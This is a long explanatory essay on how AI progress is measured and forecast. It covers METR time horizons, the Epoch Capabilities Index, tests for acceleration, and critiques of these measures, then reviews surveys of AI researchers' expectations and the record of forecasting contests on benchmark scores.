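METR's measure depends on one organisation's set of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each model. This is hard because few models have taken all the same tests. If model A scores 90 per cent on an easy benchmark and model B scores 40 per cent on a hard one, their scores can't be averaged or compared directly. But if other models took both benchmarks, their results show how much harder the second one is.

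*Item-response theory*, which testing agencies use to compare pupils who sat different exams, turns this idea into a formula. The version below comes from Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which applies it to individual questions in order to build an index of mathematical ability:

*P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))*

The model's ability is *θ* and the question's difficulty is *b*. When they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is one half. *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values of *θ*, *a* and *b* that best fit all the known results at once. The ECI uses the same kind of statistical model, but with whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

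The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 100 to both changes no predictions. Epoch AI fixes the scale of its mathematics index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, to make it comparable with the ECI. Such an index is an interval scale, like degrees Celsius, so it can show whether scores rise by more points each year, but not whether they grow exponentially.

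The ECI has risen roughly in a straight line while time horizons have risen exponentially, and these trends are consistent with each other. In METR's formula, *α*/*β* equals the logarithm of the horizon, so if *α* rises by the same amount every year, the horizon multiplies by the same factor every year. The ability score in an item-response model corresponds to *α*, so the ECI behaves like the logarithm of a time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this on METR's own data. They estimated each model's ability without converting it to minutes, then stretched and shifted the scores to match METR's chart. The two series were almost identical.

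A task's difficulty for AI rises by about the same amount with every doubling of the time it takes a human, so steady gains in ability produce exponential growth in the length of tasks models can complete. If difficulty rose by the same amount with every extra hour instead, the same gains would produce linear growth. The exponential therefore depends on how human time relates to difficulty as well as on how fast models improve. The growth is still real, since a model that can take on forty-hour tasks is worth more to an employer than one limited to one-hour tasks, however ability is measured.

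A 2025 study by Sinha and colleagues, which Ge and colleagues cite, may explain the relation. It found that small improvements in the accuracy of single steps can compound into exponential growth in the length of tasks a model can complete. Suppose a model goes wrong on 1 per cent of steps and can't recover from an error. Its chance of finishing a task falls to one half at 69 steps, or at 138 steps if the error rate is 0.5 per cent. Each halving of the error rate doubles the length of task it can finish, so a steady percentage fall in errors, like the one in the ImageNet contest, would double the horizon at regular intervals.

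Real tasks are probably less simple than this calculation, which assumes that models can't adapt to their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the growth in horizons to models getting better at doing so. METR's published results also record only whether each run succeeded. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* explains that these results can be used to infer how failures build up during a task only if the start of a long task is like a short task, an assumption that failed in a controlled test.

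### Testing for acceleration

METR's estimate of the doubling time falls when it picks a later starting date. This suggests acceleration, but choosing the starting date after seeing the data makes it a poor test. In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a better test on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizons, Epoch's mathematics index, and an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working machine-learning code without outside tools. It fitted each measure with eight curves, listed here from slowest to fastest.

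| Curve | Formula | What it means for time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt | Exponential growth |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Two exponentials with different rates |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one bend | An exponential that may change its rate once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slightly faster than exponential |
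| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A growth rate that rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | A rising growth rate |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | An exponential of an exponential |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite on a particular date |

Curves with more parameters usually fit past data better, even when they predict badly. Epoch AI therefore tested each curve on models left out of the fit. It fitted the curve to models released before a certain date, measured the curve's prediction error over the next six months (a period chosen in advance), then added one more model and repeated the process. To see how much the ranking depended on luck, it also checked whether removing a single model would have changed which curve ranked first.

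The ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Across those three, the best predictions came from fitting separate trends to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and to other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, perhaps because developers had not trained their models for its unusual restrictions. It also covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

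This is good evidence that progress sped up in about 2024, but weaker evidence about what kind of growth followed. Two straight lines would mean that AI moved once from a slower exponential to a faster one, while a quadratic or hyperbolic curve would mean that the growth rate keeps rising, with very different consequences a few years later. Several of these faster curves predicted almost as well as the reasoning split, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise rate.

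Evidence since April is mixed. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months gives no sign that growth in time horizons is still accelerating. But in a separate study of Anthropic, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities have recently risen about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate uses the ECI, so the rates can at least be meaningfully compared.

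Epoch AI did not test an S-curve or any other curve that levels off. Two of the eight curves it tested, the reasoning split and the piecewise line, could have shown a slowdown, but neither did.

### The S-curve that did not level off

Ge and colleagues had fitted a logistic curve two months earlier. Their curve, described in the first section, passed its inflection point on 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also considered a logistic curve, but they estimated that its inflection point was far in the future. METR distrusts logistic fits to data with no visible slowdown because, as Sandberg and colleagues argued, such data barely constrain the curve's ceiling.

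The two teams disagreed largely because they fitted different numbers. METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, so predicting twice the true value counts as an equally large error for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizons in minutes. On that scale, a 10% error in GPT-5's horizon of 138 minutes adds about 190 to the total squared error, while overestimating GPT-4's horizon by a factor of two adds only 29, and overestimating GPT-2's by a factor of 100 adds about 11. The last few models therefore determined almost the whole curve. Ge and colleagues' curve had a root-mean-square error of about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 for METR's exponential, but METR had not fitted its curve to minimize that error.

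Logarithms suit this question better because "exponential" describes percentage growth and the measurement errors are also proportional. METR's ranges typically extend about a factor of two in each direction. An error of 20 minutes is small for a model with a five-hour horizon but would be hundreds of times the whole horizon of a two-second model.

Later models provide a fairer test than either fit. METR's horizons for the leading models on either side of June 2025 were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 for Grok 4. The inflection point lies at half the ceiling, so the ceiling must be roughly 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had an estimated horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks, though the error range included 200. METR published that estimate about seven weeks before the date on the preprint.

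Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent range from 5.3 to 66 hours. By then METR was using the revised tasks, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 per cent. Raising the curve's ceiling by the same percentage brings it to about 310 minutes, just below the bottom of Opus 4.6's range. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is nearly eight times the adjusted ceiling, so horizons did not level off where the curve predicted.

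Ge and colleagues' more elaborate model multiplies two S-curves. The first, for the underlying language model, has its turning point in November 2024, and the second, for reasoning, in June 2026. The model's curve nearly matches METR's forecast until about July 2026 and then flattens. METR's November update shows no flattening, but only four months had passed, and Ge and colleagues had said from the start that they were offering a plausible alternative to the exponential, not a forecast.

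Their mathematics raises another problem for the simple version of the idea. They proved that a product of several equal, evenly spaced S-curves grows fastest at the beginning, when all of them are rising, and that its growth rate drops a step each time one passes its turning point. Growth has sped up since 2024, so the later S-curves would have to be steeper than the earlier ones, or new ones would have to keep arriving. Both are possible, and the sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 could count as the start of a new curve. But a hypothesis that can explain any acceleration by adding another S-curve is hard to refute, and it doesn't predict when the trend will end.

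### How long is a two-hour task?

A deeper objection is that METR's minutes may not mean what they appear to. The formula assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time task length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped that assumption in October 2026. They replaced log₂ *t* with a *spline*, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and required only that longer tasks never count as easier. They then fitted the revised formula to METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models.

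Difficulty rose with task length roughly as METR assumes, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A model therefore needs only a small gain in ability to move from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30, but a much larger gain to move from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both jumps are tenfold and look equally large on METR's chart. To compare the methods, Nguyen and Fithian hid groups of related tasks, fitted the curves to the rest and predicted the hidden results. Their version was more accurate on all 12 measures they used.

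The correction matters most for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which date from the GPT-4 era. It moves some of their horizons outside METR's 95 per cent ranges. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth. The speed-up since 2023 is unlikely to come from models crossing the flat stretch. The ECI, which does not use human task times, also sped up.

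Their result is more troubling for the measure's future. Nobody knows whether the relation between time and difficulty stays regular beyond about 30 hours, the length of METR's longest tasks at the time of the study, and METR's November update now relies on tasks longer than that. If hundred-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than thirty-hour tasks, horizons will rise quickly without much gain in ability. If difficulty climbs steeply instead, horizons will stall even while models keep improving.

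Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated runs of a model on the same task add less information than independent runs would. If the runs were independent, about 60 per cent of these sets of runs would be all successes or all failures, but the actual share is 83 per cent. Because a model usually succeeds on all its runs of a task or fails on all of them, the number of tasks limits precision much more than the number of runs does.

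Gregory Lewis has also questioned METR's figures for how long the tasks take humans and the way it joined its test sets, and both are weak points. METR combined three collections of tasks lasting from seconds to many hours: 66 very short software tasks, a broader set called HCAST, and a few machine-learning research problems of about eight hours each. If the tasks in one collection differ from those in the next in kind as well as length, a model that starts to succeed at the longer ones may have learned a new kind of work and not just how to work for longer. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) concedes that the types of task that happen to be common at a certain length strongly influence the results.

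The human times are least reliable for the longest tasks, where they now matter most. In the January revision, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) gives this as a reason to rerun the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. METR ignores failed human attempts, for example, and counting them lengthens the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. An error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation.

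An error that affects all tasks equally multiplies every horizon by the same number, which moves the line on METR's chart up or down without changing its slope. Only an error that grows with task length can change the slope. ErnestScribbler raises one such possibility, that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, and the public data can't rule it out. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are shorter than the people who did the short tasks would have needed, and true growth would be faster than METR reports.

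The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. In METR's March 2026 note, reasonable alternatives to its logistic curve cut the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent and raised the 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent. The logistic curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. If a strong model fails a few one-minute tasks, the fitted curve slopes more gently, which lowers the 80 per cent horizon and raises the 50 per cent horizon. By May 2026, METR was labelling all measurements above 16 hours unreliable, because the test had too few tasks that the best models still failed. Opus 4.6's range of 5.3 to 66 hours covers more than three and a half doublings, or about a year of progress at the recent rate, so the gap between two neighbouring points on the chart is weak evidence of a real difference between the models.

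### Cleaner than real work

In *Against the METR Graph* (January 2026), Nathan Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic. METR accepts much of this. Its tasks have clear instructions, need no knowledge of earlier conversations or of a company's existing software, and end in a result that a program can score. The people it times know about as much about the project as a new employee or a freelancer would. Someone who knows the project well would often need far less time, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't do what an experienced employee does in a day. METR has also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

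METR replies that the level may be wrong for other kinds of work, but that the growth is similar. It found exponential trends in several other fields, with horizons far longer or shorter than in software. This is a reasonable defence of the doubling time, but it works best where longer tasks are harder for AI, and in some fields they aren't. On questions about videos, METR found only a weak link between the time humans need and AI success. Nguyen and Fithian report that in April 2026 Mertens and colleagues found the same across a broad range of paid work. Without that link, neither a time horizon nor its doubling time means much. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that both the level and the growth are far lower on AI companies' own work.

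The record may also favour the kinds of task on which AI improves fastest. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Most of METR's tasks are of this kind, as are the mathematics and programming benchmarks on which Epoch AI found acceleration. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

METR's November update included some tasks of that kind. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers considered none of these tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

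The models with these failures also have forty-hour horizons, so their judgment lags behind their skill at long, checkable tasks. Judgment may still be improving at the same rate. GPT-4 was poor at hour-long software tasks in 2023, but AI could do them within two years. A single round of results can't distinguish slow growth from fast growth that started late, so METR will need to give the same judgment tasks to several generations of models before anyone can calculate a doubling time for them.

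## How AI researchers have described the pace of their own field

Musk implied in his email that people close to AI research see faster progress than people further away. Surveys offer a rough check on this. Since 2012, several groups have asked AI researchers how fast their field is moving and when machines will match people. Some of the answers predate the email, and METR's task lengths can't cover that period.

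### Hanson's poll

The economist Robin Hanson worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993. At a 2012 conference on probability in AI, he asked a few people who had spent twenty years in the field how much of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time, and whether progress had noticeably sped up. Hanson's *AI Progress Estimate* reports that they roughly shared his view that the field had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance, with no noticeable acceleration.

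By 2017 he had collected answers from fourteen more people, many of them at workshops and talks. He wanted them to judge their subfield as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can redefine a subfield to fit whatever went well. The table lists the answers that included a view on acceleration.

| Year | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
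| 2012 | Probability in AI (several people) | 5–10% | None |
| 2012 | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | None |
| 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | None |
| 2014 | Robotic grasping | under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Early human vision | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
| 2016 | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
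| 2016 | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years |

When Musk wrote his email in November 2014, Hanson had received five answers about pace. Only one reported acceleration, and it concerned robotic grasping, the field that had progressed least. The summary in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) still lists only one report of acceleration, which was correct that December but leaves out the later answers.

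The three people who reported acceleration in 2015 and 2016 dated it to between about 2011 and 2013, when deep learning began to win contests. Nobody Hanson asked in 2012 had noticed it. This suggests that veterans can miss a change of pace for a few years, especially if it starts in another subfield. The answers don't show anyone changing their mind, because the two groups were different people in different subfields.

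Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. If the field covers 5 to 10 per cent of the distance every twenty years, the whole distance takes 200 to 400 years. But this calculation assumes that the people who reported no acceleration meant that progress was linear. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* raises the possibility that researchers expect steady exponential growth and don't think of it as acceleration. If a field has covered 5 per cent of the distance and that figure doubles every five years, the rest takes about 22 years, instead of 380 at a constant 5 per cent every twenty years. Hanson's poll therefore can't distinguish linear from exponential progress, which is the main question about Musk's claim.

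### The 2016 survey

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21 per cent) replied. The survey ran in May and June 2016, shortly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. They left the subject out of the invitation so that people with strong opinions about it would be no more likely to take part.

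When asked whether machine learning had progressed faster in the first or second half of their careers, 67 per cent of respondents chose the second half and 10 per cent the first (a table in the same paper has 65 and 11). The median career was six years, so a typical respondent was comparing 2010–2013 with 2013–2016. Hanson's veterans were looking back over twenty years, mostly before deep learning, so the two groups could disagree about acceleration and both be right.

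The answer "faster" also covers very different rates of progress. If progress doubles every year, the second half of a six-year career brings eight times as much as the first, but someone who saw 10 per cent more would have given the same answer. Respondents also thought a runaway speed-up unlikely, giving a median probability of 10 per cent that AI would be vastly better than people at everything within two years of matching them.

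Grace and her co-authors also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 10 per cent chance by 2025 and a 50 per cent chance by 2061.

### How the milestones turned out

The survey included 32 narrower milestones, and some of their forecast dates have passed. Each year below is the one by which respondents, taken together, gave the milestone a 50 per cent chance of being reached.

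| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of the game Angry Birds | 2019 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2022 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat professional testers on all Atari games | 2025 | 2020 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 2022 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | By 2026 |

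Asterisk magazine's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the forecasts in 2023 and judged the researchers' overall view of progress "just right". That was reasonable then, since some milestones had come early and others late. It looks too generous now that AI has produced groundbreaking mathematics more than thirty years ahead of the forecast.

The table isn't a reliable measure of how accurate the forecasts were, though. A forecast for 2059 can so far only be shown to be too late, not too early, because the date hasn't passed. The researchers were also predicting when each task would become feasible, which the later surveys defined as when a well-resourced laboratory could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Angry Birds may have stayed unbeaten because no such laboratory chose to try.

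### From 2019 to 2023

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, reports a survey from late 2019 in which respondents as a group gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, almost the same date as in 2016. Grace's team repeated its 2016 survey in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the three rounds. In the table, "full automation" means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

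| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| High-level machine intelligence, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Second half of career faster | 67% | 56% | 60% |
| First half of career faster | 10% | 18% | 17% |

Most researchers reported acceleration in each survey, but the share was highest in 2016. This fits the growth in training compute, which was fastest before 2018, although a survey about general impressions can't confirm such a specific match.

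The date researchers forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by thirteen years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but the wider sample doesn't explain the larger shift, because authors from the two original conferences gave nearly the same date as the rest.

OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds. If most of the researchers had already known how fast language models were improving, a product anyone could use should not have moved their forecasts so far. The survey can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of other news that year, including open letters about AI risk. Still, the jump suggests that publishing in AI was not enough to keep up with the leading companies, which supports Musk's remark about direct exposure, at least for 2022.

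These surveys poorly represent the people Musk had in mind. In 2016, 82 per cent of respondents worked in academia. In 2023, the share of respondents who came from industry was only 61 per cent of the share among those who did not reply. Few respondents were specialists in forecasting AI, since only 7.6 per cent had thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive.

Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 narrower tasks with those from the 2016 survey and found that researchers had pushed back 15 of them. Researchers could thus become more optimistic about AI as a whole while expecting many specific tasks to take longer. Grace ran another round of the survey in 2024 and wrote in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* that the results were coming soon.

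### The effect of wording

Survey respondents put full automation of labor 77 years after high-level machine intelligence in 2016, 104 years after it in 2022 and 69 years after it in 2023. Yet an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better than humans should be able to do every occupation. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on LessWrong, points out that Grace meant "task" to be broad enough to include whole occupations. Full automation should then come first, or at the same time.

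Grace and her co-authors don't know why. The question about full automation followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded respondents of practical obstacles. For the question about high-level machine intelligence, respondents also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

Even for the same event, forecasts varied with how the question was asked. In 2023, half the respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave its probability at fixed points, such as ten or twenty years ahead, and their answers implied a 50 per cent chance in 34 years. The headline date of 2047 combines the two sets of answers.

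A third approach resembles Hanson's. Respondents estimated how far their own area had moved towards human level since they joined it, and the researchers extended that pace in a straight line. At that pace the median area would reach human level in 19 years, whereas Hanson's calculation gave centuries. Part of the difference must be real progress since 2012. But the 2023 respondents had typically spent only five years in their area, and they chose areas as they existed in 2023, which favours lines of research that had recently done well. Hanson's rule about using old definitions was meant to prevent this bias.

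The survey results also depend on statistical choices. Each respondent supplies only three points, and the researchers fit a smooth curve through them, then average everyone's curves. Adamczewski (2024) notes that both steps require judgement in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

Two groups of researchers whose forecasts differ by twenty years may have answered different questions. Comparing people near the research with people far from it means little unless both groups saw the same wording.

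### Experts and everyone else

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was for years the standard evidence that experts know no more than others about AI's future, but it contained a mistake. Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, from a database going back to the 1950s. The most common forecast was 15 to 25 years ahead. They reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

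AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces the second finding to a misread spreadsheet. The database had a column for "expert authority", which recorded whether a prediction rested on expert judgement without further argument, but none for expertise. An expert who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert, and a layperson who cited an expert could count as an expert. Five people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was an error.

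The results change when the predictions are grouped by who made them. The dates below come from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* and cover predictions since 2000. The last two columns come from Armstrong's reanalysis, which isn't limited to those years.

| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median date | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
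| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

Except for the futurists, people whose work was closer to general AI expected it sooner. The data are 41 public statements, each worded differently and made over more than a decade, so the exact gaps between groups are not very reliable. People who expect human-level AI as late as 2100 also have less reason to say so publicly. Another survey found little difference between the expectations of computer scientists and other academics.

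In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Toby Walsh tested whether specialists in general AI had made earlier surveys too optimistic by asking a broader group of experts when machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median date for a 50 per cent chance was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists. Grace and colleagues put the comparable figure from their machine-learning researchers at 2057, although their definition was harder to satisfy. Walsh's experts gave later dates, as he expected, but the gap is far smaller than the one between general AI researchers and everyone else.

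### Knowledge or prior optimism

Researchers on general AI might expect it sooner than others do because they know more, or because people who already expected it soon were more likely to choose to work on it. AI Impacts suggests in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* that this selection effect could bias forecasts by decades, but accepts that its data can't rule out expertise as the explanation.

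Several findings suggest that knowledge is not the whole explanation. The futurists had no special access to laboratories, yet their median date was two years earlier than the general AI researchers'. Forecasts of 15 to 25 years were also common in earlier decades, when they turned out wrong. Among the researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2023, neither seniority nor citation count made a significant difference to the expected date.

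Where respondents had studied made a much larger difference. In 2016, those with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those with one from North America expected it in 74. Different information is unlikely to explain the 44-year gap, since many of the Asian graduates worked outside Asia and both groups had published at the same conferences. Differences as large as those between experts and outsiders can evidently arise among people with much the same evidence.

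Familiarity with a field can even make its progress look slower. In 2016, North American respondents expected machines to take 41 years to replace surgeons and 124 years to replace AI researchers. When the 2023 survey asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, more respondents named one in computing or mathematics than in any other category. They may have understood better than outsiders how hard their own work is, or they may just have known more about its difficulties than about those of a surgeon's work.

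The best evidence for the knowledge explanation is that the forecast of AI researchers as a whole moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023, about halfway to 2033, the date that researchers working on general AI had given years before. If progress continues at its recent pace, the early dates will look even better. But natural optimists would look just as right in a field that happened to speed up, so one success, even on the largest question, can't show whether the early forecasters had insight or were just optimistic. Many smaller forecasts could, if they had clear outcomes and came from people with different degrees of access.

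Following the same people over time would help too, because their temperament stays roughly constant while their information changes. *Forecasting AI Progress* did this on a small scale, matching 49 respondents to its 2019 survey who had also answered in 2016. Their combined date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant, probably because the group was so small. Forecasts for several near-term milestones moved earlier. The comparison therefore can't show whether three more years in the field made researchers more or less optimistic. In 2025, the median expert on a larger panel, LEAP, expected AI to rank as a "technology of the century" by 2040, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). LEAP has since asked its members that question again, as *Experts and superforecasters update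 their AI timelines* describes. To isolate the effect of access, a panel would have to survey researchers before and after they joined a leading laboratory, along with similar researchers who stayed outside.

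## Forecasts checked against results

Forecasts of next year's test scores can be checked within a year, decades sooner than forecasts about 2060. Since 2021, several groups have collected such short-term forecasts, some from AI specialists and some from people who are good at forecasting in general. Most of the forecasts with known outcomes were too low. The famous forecasts that were too high came from leading researchers and company heads, and many concerned jobs, cars and code instead of test scores. This record partly supports the view that insiders underestimate the next model's scores and overestimate how fast the world will use it, but several of the results below don't fit that pattern.

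### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, launched a contest to predict the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. He recruited professional forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, and offered $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. Forecasters had to assign probabilities to a range of outcomes, so he could also check whether they were too confident or not confident enough. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first forecasts with the results.

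| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, high school to postgraduate | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising pictures altered to fool the program | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

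The best score on MATH was 6.9 per cent when the contest opened. Forecasters expected it to rise by about 6 points, but it rose by 43. The results on both MATH and MMLU were in the far tail of the range they had given. Steinhardt had thought the forecasters were, if anything, too bold, and was surprised that they predicted just over 50 per cent on MATH for 2025. Models reached that score three years early.

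Carelessness doesn't explain the miss. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026, and it gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50 per cent even by then. Hypermind's website limited how wide a range people could enter on some questions. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought a wider range might have saved his MMLU forecast but almost certainly not his MATH forecast.

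However, the size of the MATH error depends on a coincidence of timing. Google published its Minerva model's score of 50.3 per cent on the day the forecasts fell due. The previous record was about 7 per cent, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have been too high. The forecasters were still wrong about what was possible in the summer of 2022, but when scores move in jumps, the error on a single date is a poor measure of how wrong they were. They could have allowed for a jump. An older language test, LAMBADA, had gone from 7.3 to 49 per cent within a year of its publication, as a reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out.

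Forecasters who had learned from the first year did better in the second. Steinhardt made his own forecasts in July 2022. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the MATH result was 69.6 per cent, slightly below the middle of his range, and that the MMLU result was somewhat above the middle. Crowd forecasts on another site, Metaculus, were about as accurate. Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a result on MMLU.

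One forecaster skipped the MMLU question because they had known the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 "many months before the public". That score later settled the question. This is an unusually clear example of the advantage Musk attributed to direct exposure. But the forecaster only had early knowledge of one number, and Steinhardt had come reasonably close without it in his public reasoning.

### Experts against superforecasters

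The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger comparison, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, or *superforecasters*, generalists with an excellent record of forecasting world events. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had given to the AI outcomes that occurred.

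| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave these outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, though still less than even odds. Their better scores may reflect knowledge of the field, but the tournament's climate experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts were less accurate. They thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters said $4.50 and the actual figure was $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters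 expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Two climate questions can't settle whether the AI experts knew more or were just more optimistic, but they make it harder to credit the better scores to knowledge alone.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in neither group beat a formula that extended the current trend or one that assumed no change. These formulas were hard to beat because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which "no change" is an excellent guess.

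### Overtaken within months

In 2025 the institute started LEAP, a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters that it surveys every month. Its members had seen the earlier underestimates but still underestimated progress on several measures.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast was 14 per cent for 2026 and 33 per cent for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. That appears to be about five years ahead of the median forecast, but the section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader noted that earlier models had solved three between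 them.

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked forecasters to predict the longest task, by METR's measure, that any model would complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. If the 1.5-hour figure had doubled every 131 days, the rate METR had published in January, it would have reached nearly six hours by the end of December. The panel's forecasts therefore implied a slowdown, and a simple extrapolation would have served the panel better.

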